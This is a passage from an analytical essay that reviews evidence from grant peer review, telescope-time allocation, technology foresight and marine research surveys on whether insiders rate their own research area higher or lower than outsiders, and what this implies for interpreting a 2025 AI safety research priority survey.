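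Rivalry therefore looks unlikely as the main cause, but that doesn't mean experts saw more flaws. The evidence that they did comes largely from ruling out other explanations, because scores alone can't show what an evaluator noticed. Different standards would also fit the data. An insider may compare a proposal with the best work in the field, while an outsider compares it with a vague idea of decent medical research and gives it the benefit of the doubt. The insider would then give a lower score even if both had noticed the same flaws.

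The experiment also didn't settle who was right. Boudreau and colleagues designed it so that they wouldn't need to know the proposals' true quality, which is hard to establish even after someone has done the research. They argue that the closest experts were more discerning, particularly about good proposals. Their evidence is that removing some of the noise from the experts' ranking made it differ more from the group's, but only among the high-quality proposals. That could happen because the experts' ranking was more accurate or because the experts shared a bias. So although the own-area effect was negative, the own-area bias could have been negative or zero.

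### Reviewers who knew the applicants' names

Most funders tell reviewers who the applicants are, so friendship and reputation can outweigh any harshness. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) looked for the same pattern under these conditions in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*. They work at the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which had organized reviews for a biomedical funder between 2009 and 2012. Their data cover 1,450 reviews of 725 applications by 1,044 reviewers. Two people reviewed each application without discussing it with each other.

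Reviewers scored an application's scientific merit from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst) and their own expertise from 1.0 (highest) to 5.0 (lowest). An expertise score of 1.0 to 1.9 meant the application was in the reviewer's specific area of active research, and 2.0 to 2.9 meant it was in their general area. About 90% of reviewers rated themselves 2.0 or better. The study therefore mostly compares experts with other experts whose work is slightly closer to the application, and it includes no real outsiders.

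Even so, the closer experts were harsher. The merit score was 0.15 points worse for each standard deviation of additional expertise, and 0.84 points worse across the full range of expertise in the data. The relationship was linear, as in the medical school experiment. But expertise explained only a little of the disagreement, since adding it to the model reduced the unexplained variation within applications by 2.4%.

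The studies' agreement is encouraging because they measured expertise in different ways and only one hid the applicants' names. Both results run opposite to Li's finding for NIH grants. But Gallo and colleagues used existing reviews, without random assignment. Their model adjusts for differences between applications but not for each reviewer's severity, which would have been hard to estimate because most people reviewed only one or two applications. The same pattern would appear if people who describe themselves as leading experts were strict with all applications, whatever the topic.

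Gallo and colleagues found that seniority made a difference, which Boudreau and colleagues had not. In the final model, one standard deviation of expertise worsened the score by 0.09 points when reviewer and applicant were both senior, by about 0.25 when one of them was junior, and by about 0.40 when both were. Gallo and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers may forgive weaknesses in a proposal because they know the applicant's past work. Reviewers at the medical school could not do this because the names were hidden. Rivalry does not explain the result well, since established scientists are usually stronger competitors than beginners, yet the reviewer's expertise counted most against beginners.

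However, the evidence for one argument against rivalry is mixed. Boudreau and colleagues noted that close evaluators' scores were no more spread out than distant evaluators' scores. A wider spread might have suggested that some evaluators were acting strategically. Gallo and colleagues did find a wider spread among the most expert reviewers, which they plausibly attributed to low scores being more variable in general.

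### Scores, comments and agreement in later studies

Astronomers have since produced data on this question, because some observatories now ask applicants for telescope time to review one another's proposals. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of this system with 167 volunteers at the European Southern Observatory. The team checked whether experts graded more harshly, as Gallo and colleagues had found, but the differences were only statistically marginal.

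A much larger data set comes from ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile. Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process*, examined nearly 15,000 rankings by more than 1,000 reviewers. Reviewers who called a proposal's topic their own field ranked it neither better nor worse than average, while those with "some knowledge" ranked proposals slightly better than average. The experts were less favorable than reviewers with some knowledge, which fits the harshness view, but they were no harsher than average, which seems to count against it.

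The ranking method makes that neutral result hard to interpret. Each ALMA reviewer ranked ten proposals from 1 to 10, so every reviewer's average rank was 5.5. This removes differences in strictness between reviewers, but it can also hide harshness toward a reviewer's own field. A reviewer who received ten proposals from that field and disliked them all would still have to rank one first. Since ALMA matched about 90% of assignments to the reviewer's expertise, many reviewers may have ranked proposals mostly from their own field.

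If experts notice more, their written comments should also be better, but the evidence on this conflicts. Applicants in the European trial seldom rated experts' comments as unhelpful or non-experts' comments as very helpful. However, *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) found that the perceived quality of a review depended little on whether its writer claimed expertise. A helpful comment doesn't necessarily expose a flaw, so neither result directly tests whether experts notice more flaws.

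*Investigating the effect of publication text similarity between reviewers and authors* (2025) tried to measure rigor more objectively. It compared reviewers' publications with the authors' for 2,147 papers in the journal *eLife* and counted how often the reviews used statistical terms. Reviewers whose work was more similar to the authors' did not use these terms more often. But a reviewer doesn't need statistical terms to point out that an experiment used the wrong mice, and papers that *eLife* went on to publish probably had fewer serious flaws to find.

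The flaw-detection explanation is harder to reconcile with how often experts agree. If a proposal has a serious flaw that any specialist would recognize, two specialists should give more similar scores than two people who might both miss it. Gallo and colleagues found no such advantage. They counted an average score better than 2.0 as fundable and checked whether both reviewers had put the application on the same side of that line. For applications that passed, pairs with higher expertise agreed 33% of the time and pairs with lower expertise 35%. For those that failed, the figures were 82% and 81%.

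Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined a far larger sample of 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Before the analysis, they predicted that hand-picked subject experts would agree with one another more than general panel members did, but the experts disagreed slightly more. The study measured only how far apart the scores were, so it doesn't show whether the experts were harsher.

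Experts could still be noticing more flaws if they notice different ones or disagree about how serious they are. One reviewer may worry about the statistics and another about the choice of patients, and both may be right. But these differences weaken the claim that an insider's low score is the more accurate one. A funder would learn more from the reasons several insiders give than from a single insider's score.

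### What harsh insiders would do in a priority survey

This view predicts that specialists in a priority survey will rate their own area lower than outsiders rate it, with the largest gap on tractability. Someone who has worked on interpretability for years knows which methods failed on larger models and how long the last advance took, while an outsider may know only the area's published successes.

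The flaw-detection explanation implies that the gap would be larger for tractability than for importance, but neither grant study tested this. The medical school asked its evaluators about impact, which is nearer to importance, and close evaluators were harsher there too. Gallo and colleagues analyzed a single overall score that combined feasibility, potential impact and several other criteria.

A survey could also help show whether specialists are harsh because they see real flaws or because they are competing with one another. A grant reviewer who marks down a competitor's proposal may leave more money for his own, but a survey respondent who marks down his own area hurts himself along with his competitors. Harshness that comes from rivalry should therefore disappear in a priority survey, while doubts based on real obstacles should remain.

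At the medical school, close and distant evaluators penalized novel proposals about equally, as far as the small sample could show. If people treat research areas the same way, insiders and outsiders would both give a very unusual area low ratings, and it could rank near the bottom without any own-area effect.

In the 2025 survey, people who chose the general theory of deep learning as their expertise gave it low ratings. This is consistent with specialists judging their own field more harshly, but outsiders might have rated the theory higher or even lower.

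## The view that high ratings reflect knowledge or the choice of field

Insiders could be right to rate their own area higher than outsiders do, since they may know things about it that outsiders don't. They may also have joined the area because they already thought highly of it. People who hold this view accept that the own-area effect is real and positive, but deny that most of it is bias.

The claim about knowledge is easier to test than the claim about career choices, because research grants eventually produce results to compare with the reviewers' opinions.

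### Nearly 100,000 applications to one funder

The most thorough test used grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main U.S. government funder of medical research. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 for the R01, the agency's standard research grant. She found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

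An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), describes how the committees work. Each has 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who serve four-year terms, and 10 to 20 temporary members, who join as needed. Up to three members, mostly permanent ones, first read and score each application. The committee rejects the weakest third to half without discussion, then discusses the rest and votes on them anonymously. NIH funds applications in order of score until the money runs out.

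Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members, and looked at whether those members were permanent or temporary. She didn't just compare applicants who had related reviewers with applicants who had none, because good scientists get cited more.

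Suppose a permanent committee member has cited Anna and a temporary member has cited Ben. Permanent and temporary members have similar scientific qualifications, so a citation from either should be about equally good evidence of an applicant's ability. But permanent members have more influence on the committee. If applicants like Anna do better than applicants like Ben, it is probably because the member who cited them had more influence and helped them.

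The two groups of applicants looked similar. Among those with one related reviewer, the work in the application later received an average of 11.4 citations if the reviewer was permanent and 10.3 if the reviewer was temporary, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Li also needed to judge the applications that NIH had rejected. R01 applications require such strong preliminary results that scientists often apply with nearly finished research, which they commonly publish even if NIH turns them down. Li therefore searched each applicant's papers for titles and abstracts that matched the title of the application. For example, she matched an application about traumatic brain injury and marrow stromal cells to the same scientist's paper on treating brain-injured rats with those cells. She counted only papers published within a year of the review, which was probably too soon for the grant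 to have funded them, and added up their citations through 2008.

If funding increased citations, committees would look better at judging quality than they were. Li checked for this by comparing funded and unfunded applications with similar scores. NIH's institutes have separate budgets, so one may fund a diabetes project while another rejects a cancer project with the same score. Funding had no detectable effect on her measure of quality.

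### How to tell favoritism from knowledge

An applicant with a related reviewer can have better odds even if nobody is biased. Suppose a committee funds only applications it expects to be worth at least 8 out of 10, and expects a typical application to be worth 5. Praise from a reviewer who works on something else might raise its estimate to 7. The same praise from a reviewer who works on the topic might raise it to 9, because that reviewer can judge the application better. The committee funds only the second application, though neither reviewer favored anyone. Criticism from the related reviewer also carries more weight, but it hurts applicants less than praise helps them, since the committee would have rejected most of them anyway.

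To separate bias from knowledge, Li looked at how a related reviewer's effect changes with the quality of the application. Bias helps all applications, while knowledge helps good ones and hurts bad ones. The invented numbers in this table show how each would change an application's chance of funding.

| Quality of application | No related reviewer | Related reviewer with bias only | Related reviewer with knowledge only | Related reviewer with both |
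|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Average | 20% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Strong | 30% | 35% | 35% | 40% |

Bias adds five percentage points to the chance of funding in every row. Knowledge makes that chance rise more steeply with quality, from 5% to 35% instead of from 10% to 30%. When a reviewer has both, a weak application's chance is still 10%, because bias adds back the five points it loses when the reviewer recognizes its weakness.

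Leaving out her adjustments for other differences between applicants and committees, the equation Li estimated was:

chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × related + d × related × quality

Here c measures bias and d measures knowledge. If quality is −1 for a weak application, 0 for an average one and 1 for a strong one, the last column of the table has a = 20, b = 10, c = 5 and d = 5. If reviewers marked down their rivals, c would be negative, so the method doesn't assume that bias is favorable.

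### Biased, better informed, and slightly useful on balance

About 21.4% of the applications scored well enough for funding. Each additional related reviewer who was permanent instead of temporary raised an applicant's chance of scoring that well by about 0.5 percentage points, or 0.7 points when Li also adjusted for the applicant's background and record. The advantage from each such reviewer was small, but it added up for applicants who had several.

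When she separated the two causes, she found evidence of both. She estimated c at 0.68 percentage points, so related reviewers raised the chance of funding for applicants in their own area by about that much, whatever the application's quality. Her estimate of d was also positive. For applicants with one related reviewer, an extra 51 citations (one standard deviation of her quality measure) raised the chance of funding by 1.6 points if that reviewer was permanent and 0.7 points if temporary. Committees were therefore about twice as responsive to quality when the reviewer who knew the subject was a permanent, more influential member.

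Li then simulated committees that treated applicants related to permanent members as unrelated, which removes both the favoritism and the knowledge. About 2,500 applications would have changed status, and the funded group as a whole would have earned about 3% fewer citations. In the published abstract, Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

So NIH did slightly better with its biased experts than it would have done by ignoring their connections. But the simulation compared only those two options, and a funder would prefer to keep the experts' knowledge while removing their favoritism. Li was not optimistic about that in the American Economic Association interview *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), where she said that asking experts for all their information without their conflicts of interest "becomes a much harder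 problem".

She also pointed out a loss that the simulation leaves out. If a field looks like a club, students from outside its usual circles may never enter it, and citation counts won't include the work they would have done. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), she had already asked whether a researcher who expects the funder to be biased against her field would put as much effort into her research and application. A 3% gain in citations could easily be smaller than these losses, but nobody has measured them.

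### What citations miss

The study depends on citations as a measure of quality, and they could mislead in either direction. Scientists may cite well-known colleagues partly because they are well known. If reviewers favor the same people for the same reason, the citations will make the favoritism look justified. Li acknowledged that this would make her underestimate bias.

The measure also gives about 86% of applications a value of zero, because Li found no matching paper or because nobody had cited the paper she found. Some of these applications must have been good. The applicant may have chosen a different title for the paper, or needed two years to publish it. If a related reviewer recognized such an application and argued for it, the data would show the reviewer helping an application of zero quality. Some of what the equation counts as bias could therefore be expertise.

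Splitting the applications by quality gives stronger evidence that related reviewers helped good applications than that they protected bad ones. In a version of the analysis that counted papers published up to five years after the review, a related permanent reviewer raised the chances of the top quarter by 1.7 percentage points and changed those of the bottom quarter by −0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.4. This looks like the last column of the invented table, in which bias offsets the harm that reviewers' knowledge would do to weak applications. But the bottom quarter's true change could be a drop of almost a full point, which would leave less for bias to explain, so the split doesn't settle the matter.

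Li also had only the committee's final score for each application, because NIH destroys the individual scores after the meeting. She inferred what related reviewers did from their committees' decisions, so she couldn't tell whether these reviewers gave higher scores themselves or persuaded their colleagues to.

Even perfect citation counts would measure success within science, not whether research meets Weinberg's external criteria, such as improving human life. A reviewer who can predict which brain-injury study other scientists will cite may be no better than others at judging whether brain injury deserves more money than diabetes.

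### Whether reviewers close to a proposal predict its results

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder of mostly medical research, keeps each reviewer's scores. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024), a draft for a July 2024 National Bureau of Economic Research conference, analyzes 16,636 scores that 72 reviewers gave to 5,769 proposals between 2012 and 2018. The reviewers scored the proposals separately before meeting as a committee, so the committee's discussion had not influenced the scores.

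The team measured how close each reviewer was to each proposal much as the medical school experiment had, but compared the texts using a language model instead of a librarian's index terms. An endocrinologist in the sample was very close to a proposal on treating pre-diabetes in obese patients (0.93), less close to one on colorectal cancer (0.78), and far from one on brain disorders (0.41). The team called a reviewer an expert on a proposal if the closeness was at least 0.83, which was true of the top quarter of reviewer-proposal pairs, so the same person could be an expert on some proposals and not on others.

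The foundation funded about 17% of the proposals. Franzoni and colleagues waited at least five years and then collected the publications that acknowledged these grants. They also collected data on the publications' citations, their citations relative to other papers in the same field and year, and the attention they got from news media, social media and policy reports.

Taken together, the reviewers' scores predicted these results weakly or not at all, but the experts' scores did predict them. With scores sorted into five groups from best to worst, each step down in an expert's score went with 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations. A step down in a non-expert's score went with no statistically significant difference.

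This is better evidence for the knowledge argument than Li's, because it links each prediction to the person who made it. It also shows that fame is a poor substitute for closeness. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had somewhat more influence on funding decisions than other reviewers, but their scores were no better at predicting the results.

But the experts also made larger errors, on average, than non-experts did. The team placed each funded proposal in one of five groups according to its results and compared that with the group the reviewer's score had put it in. Experts were more accurate when they gave poor scores and less accurate when they gave the best ones, because they tended to expect too much of those proposals.

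Experts can predict the order of proposals better than non-experts and still miss by more on average. Suppose three proposals end up in groups 3, 4 and 5, where 1 is best, and an expert had put them in groups 1, 2 and 3. The expert got the order right but was two groups too optimistic about each proposal. A non-expert who put all three in group 3 would have missed by only one group on average, but would not have helped the funder choose between them. Like the experts Li studied at NIH, the expert in this example judges relative quality better but favors their own field.

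Franzoni and colleagues doubt that attachment to a field explains the errors. They argue that attached reviewers would inflate poor scores as much as good ones, whereas the experts' poor scores were accurate. This argument isn't convincing, because a reviewer who adds the same bonus to every proposal in her area can still produce accurate rejections and over-optimistic approvals, as long as her judgments contain some noise. A proposal that ends up in the bottom group despite the bonus must have looked terrible to her, so it probably deserves to be there. The top group, however, will fill up with proposals that got in only because of the bonus. The team's other explanations, such as experts overestimating the importance of results in their own domain, also remain possible.

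The experts were slightly more generous overall, with an average score group of 2.85 against 3.01 for non-experts, where lower is better. Boudreau and colleagues found the opposite when they assigned proposals to evaluators at random. The foundation's staff assigned them partly by competence, so its experts may have received proposals that differed in unrecorded ways. But among funded proposals, those that experts had read did worse on all four measures of results, so better proposals are unlikely to explain the experts' generosity.

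Another difficulty is that nobody can see how the rejected proposals would have turned out. The team corrected for this using each reviewer's workload, which ranged from 1 to 189 proposals in a month. They assumed that a heavy workload makes funding decisions more haphazard but is unrelated to the quality of the research. This assumption could fail if grant programs that attract many applications also attract a different kind of research. The findings held without the correction, which is somewhat reassuring.

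Assigning proposals at random would remove the doubt about how reviewers were matched to proposals. Franzoni registered such an experiment, *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, in December 2025. She planned to give each reviewer one biomedical proposal, chosen at random from either those close to the reviewer's own work or those further from it. She aimed to collect at least 490 predictions and compare them with what the projects produced.

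### People who chose an area because they thought it mattered

Experts may also rate their field highly because they chose it for its importance or interest. In the 2013 draft, Li quotes an NIH reviewer who specialized in neurotoxicology, the study of how poisons affect the nervous system. He considered it the area of real current interest and admitted to thinking that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". He may have thought so as a student and entered the field for that reason, rather than coming to this opinion after working in it for too long.

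If people go into the areas they think are important, insiders will rate their own area higher than outsiders do, even if no one's opinion changes. This explanation should apply especially well to questions about importance. The physicist who changed fields to study deception in AI systems had in effect already answered the 2025 survey's importance question. Others may have entered an area because a supervisor worked on it or because it suited their skills, and the explanation doesn't apply to them.

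Even a gap with such an innocent origin may be harmful, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose several areas are all worth exactly 3.5 on the survey's five-point scale, but people misjudge each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a point. Everybody joins the area that looks best to them and then reports an honest opinion of all the areas. Ignoring the scale's upper limit of 5, the averages are as follows.

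| Areas to choose from | Insiders' average rating of their area | Outsiders' average rating of the same area | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.9 |

Insiders in this example overrate every area even though nobody is promoting anything, because the people most likely to join an area are those who happened to overestimate it. Economists call a similar effect the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated the item's value. The insiders' error grows when there are more areas to choose from, because a person is then more likely to have picked a favorite by overestimating it.

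The error also depends on how much people disagree. Suppose two areas are both worth 3.5, but opinions about one have a standard deviation of 1 and opinions about the other have a standard deviation of 0.5. Insiders will rate the more controversial area at about 4.2 and the other at about 3.7. A survey of only insiders would therefore rank the controversial area first, although the two are equally good. In AI safety, this would favor speculative areas, about which people can reasonably hold very different opinions, over those with a long track record.

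The calculation assumes that opinions differ only by chance, which someone who trusts insiders should dispute. People who choose a career carefully may have read more and thought harder about the options than people who rate them for a survey. If so, their mistakes are smaller, and the better areas do attract more of them. An insider's high rating is then some evidence that the area is good, because it comes from a person who cared enough about the answer to spend years acting on it. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the person chose, which readers can't judge from the rating alone.

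Choice also affects ratings when people leave an area. Someone who works on an area for four years, concludes that it will not work and moves to another becomes an outsider to the first. She knows more about its problems than most outsiders, and possibly more than the insiders who stayed, but a survey comparing the two groups will count her low rating with those of people who never worked there. The remaining insiders will be those who still believe in the area. If people often leave for this reason, outsiders' ratings reflect more knowledge than the word "outsider" implies.

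### What the choice of field can't explain

Suppose the neurotoxicologist was right about his field when he entered it. Twenty years later, another branch of medicine may be more promising, and he may not have noticed, or may not want to. Li points out that reviewers have invested heavily in their expertise, from graduate school to setting up a laboratory. Changing fields would mean losing much of that investment, which gives him a reason to keep believing his field is best. So although his choice of field explains why he thought highly of it at first, it doesn't explain why he still does.

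This matters more where the facts change quickly. An AI safety researcher may have chosen her area when language models could barely hold a conversation. If the models have since changed so much that the problem she works on no longer arises, an honest report of her original reasons would mislead a funder. Her rating can therefore become biased toward her own area if it stays the same while the area's merit falls.

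A gap could also combine an early belief with a later bonus. Li's study can't separate the two, because the reviewers had all chosen their fields before they joined a committee. She defines bias as help that citations don't justify. A reviewer might give that help because he wants his field to grow, or because he has always believed that its discoveries save lives in ways that citation counts don't reflect. In the second case, he would be applying a standard that Li didn't measure and that might be better than citations.

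Finally, an area's founders may have been wrong about its importance. If their case was persuasive but mistaken, most of the people who joined later were those it had persuaded, and they taught it to their students. If fifty such insiders all rate the area 5, their ratings aren't fifty independent opinions, because few people joined without agreeing with the founders. A funder would still have to examine the founders' argument.

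## Whether evidence on single proposals applies to whole fields

Much of the evidence that specialists are harsher or better informed comes from grant reviewers, who judge one project at a time. Respondents to a priority survey rate whole areas, and a specialist can rate an area highly while judging the proposals within it harshly.

### A weak proposal in a strong field

Suppose a funder sends an interpretability researcher a proposal to find the parts of a language model that produce false answers. The applicants plan to use a method that has worked on small models. She tried it on a larger model last year and it failed, so she gives the proposal 3 out of 10. A hardware security specialist, who knows only about the published success, gives it 7. A month later, both answer a survey on research priorities, and she rates the importance of interpretability 5 while he rates it 3.

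She scored the proposal four points lower than he did and the field two points higher. Her scores are consistent because the funder asked two different questions: first whether this project was a good way to do interpretability, and then whether interpretability was worth doing. She may even have marked the proposal down because she thinks the field matters and doesn't want its money wasted.

A proposal's score therefore has a part that concerns the field:

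score = view of the field + view of the proposal compared with others in the field + rater severity + noise

When every proposal in a competition comes from one field, a reviewer's opinion of that field raises or lowers all her scores by the same amount. It can't change her ranking of the proposals, and an analyst can't tell it apart from how harshly she scores in general. In the medical school experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, all 150 proposals concerned one disease. Their main estimate subtracts each evaluator's general scoring level, including any extra points an evaluator gave every proposal because the disease seemed to deserve more research. The estimate therefore can't show how the evaluators would have ranked this disease against others.

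Some causes of an own-area effect also work differently for proposals and fields. A specialist can look for mistakes in a proposal's method, sample and timetable, but a survey's short description of an area gives her little to criticize. She has to fill in the rest from memory, and may picture the best work in the area, or her own. Choice of field can raise ratings only of whole fields, since many people enter an area because they believe in it, long before the proposals they review are written.

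The grant results may still apply to fields, since a field is made up of projects. A specialist who finds serious flaws in nearly every interpretability proposal she reads should start to doubt the area's tractability, but not its importance, because a problem doesn't become less serious when current methods fail. The flaws are weak evidence even about tractability, because funders pay for the best proposals. A field with forty poor proposals and five excellent ones can be a very good use of money.

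### How two grant studies can report opposite signs

Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work, while Li found that applicants to the NIH had better chances when reviewers worked on related research. The two studies also differ in several other ways, and the table compares them with two others that fall between them.

| Study | Who counted as close | What the data record | Effect of closeness |
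|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Evaluators who had published on the proposal's topics | Individual scores | Lower scores |
| Gallo and colleagues | Reviewers who rated their own expertise highly | Individual scores | Lower scores |
| Franzoni and colleagues | Reviewers whose publications resembled the proposal's text | Individual scores | Slightly higher scores |
| Li | Reviewers who had cited the applicant | Committee decisions | Better chance of funding |

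The measures of closeness identify different people. At the medical school, two researchers who publish on the same topics would count as close even if they had spent twenty years attacking each other's theories of a disease. Scientists sometimes cite work to criticize it, but more often because they found it useful, so Li's related reviewers probably included more admirers and fewer opponents. Her comparison of permanent and temporary committee members also measures the effect of giving a likely admirer more influence, not the difference between insiders' and outsiders' opinions.

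On an NIH committee, a member can also help an application without scoring it generously. Suppose a specialist privately thinks an application deserves a 6 out of 10, while her colleagues lean toward a 5 because of a problem with the statistics. She explains that the problem is harmless, and they raise their scores to 6. Her presence has helped the application, though she did not inflate her own score to favor her field. At the medical school, the evaluators never met, so a specialist could not tell the others that an apparent flaw was harmless.

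Hiding applicants' names, which the medical school did and the NIH did not, can't explain the whole difference, because Gallo and colleagues found that insiders were harsher even when reviewers knew the names.

The last difference is whether a specialist's strictness can take money away from their own field. At the medical school, all 12 winners would be working on the same disease whatever the evaluators did, so harsh scores took no money from the field. At the NIH, applications on different subjects can compete for one institute's budget, so a low score may send the money to another subject. A reviewer there can have a reason to oppose a rival's application but also a reason to support it, because it would bring money to the subject they share. Specialists answering a priority survey have much less reason to oppose a rival, but they still have a reason to support their subject.

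No single difference between the studies explains all the results in the table. Franzoni and colleagues, like the medical school team, used individual scores and measured closeness from publications, yet their experts were slightly generous. Whether experts favor or penalize proposals close to their own work seems to depend on several features of the setting, so it is risky to predict from either study alone what specialists will do in a survey of fields.

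### What top experts expected of new technologies

Direct evidence requires specialists and other people to rate the same topics. Such evidence is thin, and the studies define specialists more loosely than the best grant studies do. Most of the evidence suggests that specialists favor their own subjects, but one relevant test found no difference.

In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) examines two national Delphi surveys of future technologies, one from Germany in 1993 and one from Austria in 1998. He reports that people who rated their own knowledge more highly were also more optimistic. He attributes this to their involvement in the work and to their underestimating how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and get people to adopt it. Top experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. This fits self-interest,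 since business people often have the most to gain from a technology's success, but they may also know more about what will sell.

These experts were most optimistic about whether innovations would be realized, how innovative they were, and whether their country could lead in exploiting them commercially. Their optimism about realization conflicts with the prediction that insiders, who know the obstacles, will be most critical on tractability. It also weakens the case for trusting specialists' tractability ratings more than their importance ratings, which seemed to follow from Weinberg's distinction between internal and external criteria. The conflict is only partial, because an innovation can work in the laboratory and still not sell. A materials scientist may be good at judging whether an alloy can be made but poor at judging whether car manufacturers will use it. The tractability question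 in the 2025 AI safety survey concerned progress in research, so it was closer to asking whether the alloy can be made.

Tichy calls the experts' optimism a bias, but there is stronger evidence that experts are more optimistic about their own areas than that this optimism is mistaken. The Austrian survey looked fifteen years ahead, to about 2013, so nobody could fully check its forecasts in 2002. The experts might have been right to expect more than other respondents did.

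The optimism in the Delphi study was also strongest for the least pioneering innovations. If it came from how experts chose their fields, it should have been strongest for speculative work. It looks more like the result of experts picturing small improvements to things they already know how to make.

The design of the Austrian survey limits what it can show about whole fields. Tichy (2000) describes the design in *Marktnischen mit Chancen auf österreichische Themenführerschaft*, an article on market niches in which Austria might lead. The organizers chose seven fields, including materials, organic food, medical technology and lifelong learning. In each field, a working group of experts picked about 40 innovations in which Austria could become a leader. The organizers then sent the list of about 270 innovations to 3,750 other experts. Over two rounds, these experts graded the innovations for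 innovativeness, importance and feasibility on a five-step scale and stated how well they knew each subject. ITAS, a German technology assessment institute, puts the number of respondents at around 3,200 in its *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003), but this figure may double-count people who answered in both rounds.

Each expert received the questionnaire for only one field, so the top experts on a new kind of steel were compared with other people in materials, not with specialists in organic food. If everyone in materials overrated materials, this comparison would not reveal it.

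Tichy explains that the answers would not have been comparable if the materials experts had been "hard technology fans" and the food experts "green dreamers" (his phrases, in translation), so the organizers also asked all seven groups 17 identical questions on broad trends, with at least one key question from each field. The groups differed somewhat in their basic attitudes, but their assessments of the individual innovations did not differ significantly.

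That result counts against a large own-area effect between fields. With a few hundred respondents per field, even a moderate gap should have been detectable. But the shared questions were meant to test general attitudes, and few came from any one field. A materials scientist may also care a great deal about the alloy he has worked on for ten years but have no special attachment to a broad trend in materials.

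Respondents' occupations made more difference. Scientists gave better grades than average for innovativeness, importance and the chance of Austrian leadership in research, while business people were the most positive about commercial exploitation. Tichy took this as a sign that people were not very critical of their own line of work. Lenient grading could explain why scientists gave good grades on most questions, but not why business people were more positive than scientists about commercial exploitation, the question that concerned business most directly. Scientists also graded the list as a whole as more important than other respondents did, but graded the top-scoring innovations as less important.

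### Marine scientists ranking one another's questions

A survey of ocean research comes closer to the comparison a funder would want, because every respondent judged every topic. Rudd (2014), in *Scientists' perspectives on global ocean research priorities*, condensed 657 research questions from earlier exercises into 67, spread fairly evenly over the physical, ecological and social sciences. He invited scientists who had recently published in marine journals, and 2,187 completed the survey, or 15.3% of those who received it. The respondents were 1,429 ecological, 604 physical and 154 social scientists.

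Because nobody can sensibly rank 67 questions at one sitting, Rudd showed each respondent four at a time and asked which was the most important and which the least. After 36 of these choices, the respondent had seen every question at least twice. A statistical model then estimated how likely each person was to choose each question as the most important of the 67. Each person's scores add up to 100, so the average score is 1.49, and a question with a score of 2 matters twice as much to that person as a question with a score of 1.

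Like ALMA's rankings, this method removes differences in how harshly raters score, but it makes the scores relative. An ecologist who gives more to ecology has to give less to something else, so a gap could come from overrating ecology or underrating another subject.

The three groups' median priority scores differed significantly on every question except the one on managing coral reefs. The table shows some of these differences.

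| Subject of the question | Physical scientists | Ecological scientists | Social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in ocean currents driven by heat and salt | 3.14 | 1.40 | 0.39 |
| Including oceans in climate models | 2.14 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Decline of top predators | 1.08 | 2.20 | 1.09 |
| Capacity of marine life to adapt | 0.69 | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.26 | 0.42 | 2.69 |
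| Costs and benefits of ways to manage the ocean | 0.34 | 0.41 | 2.85 |
| Warmer-climate species colonizing polar waters | 1.36 | 1.03 | 0.45 |
| Job creation | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the first six rows, the group that studies the subject gave it the highest score. Compliance with rules came 58th out of 67 overall but 8th among social scientists. The last two rows are exceptions. Physical scientists cared more than ecologists about species moving into polar waters, and social scientists put job creation at the bottom, as the other groups did.

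Examples can mislead because it is easy to choose the questions with the biggest gaps, so it is fairer to sort the questions by subject first. About 20 of the 67 are mainly about human behavior, economics or government, and social scientists scored 19 of those higher than either of the other groups did. The median scores for those 20 questions averaged about 2.0 among social scientists, 0.6 among ecological scientists and 0.5 among physical scientists. A gap of more than three to one is large, although these scores are shares of a total and don't convert into points on a five-point scale.

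The two groups of natural scientists agreed much more with each other, with seven questions in the top ten of both. Only one question, on the combined effects of several stresses on the ocean, was in the top ten of all three groups. Geography mattered less than discipline, and scientists from seven regions of the world shared five of their top ten questions. Most respondents to the 2025 AI safety survey had a background in computer science, so differences between them may be more like those between marine physicists and ecologists.

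But a discipline is only a rough proxy for an area. Rudd's figures group an ecologist who studies sharks with one who studies seaweed, though only the first is an insider on the decline of top predators. Averaging over the whole discipline hides part of the effect if people mainly favor their own topic, but captures most of it if they favor the outlook they learned in their training. The statistical model probably hides a little more, because it pulls each person's scores toward the average of all respondents, most of whom were ecologists.

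Outsiders may also have passed over questions they didn't understand. The question on "benthopelagic coupling", which concerns how sea life moves carbon between the ocean and the atmosphere, scored 2.62 with physical scientists and 0.53 with social scientists, some of whom may not have known the term. Rudd found that people in all three disciplines were almost equally consistent in their choices, so social scientists were not guessing more than the others. But someone who always skipped unfamiliar terms would also be consistent. Part of the gap may therefore reflect outsiders' lack of knowledge, and if so, the insiders' scores were more accurate.

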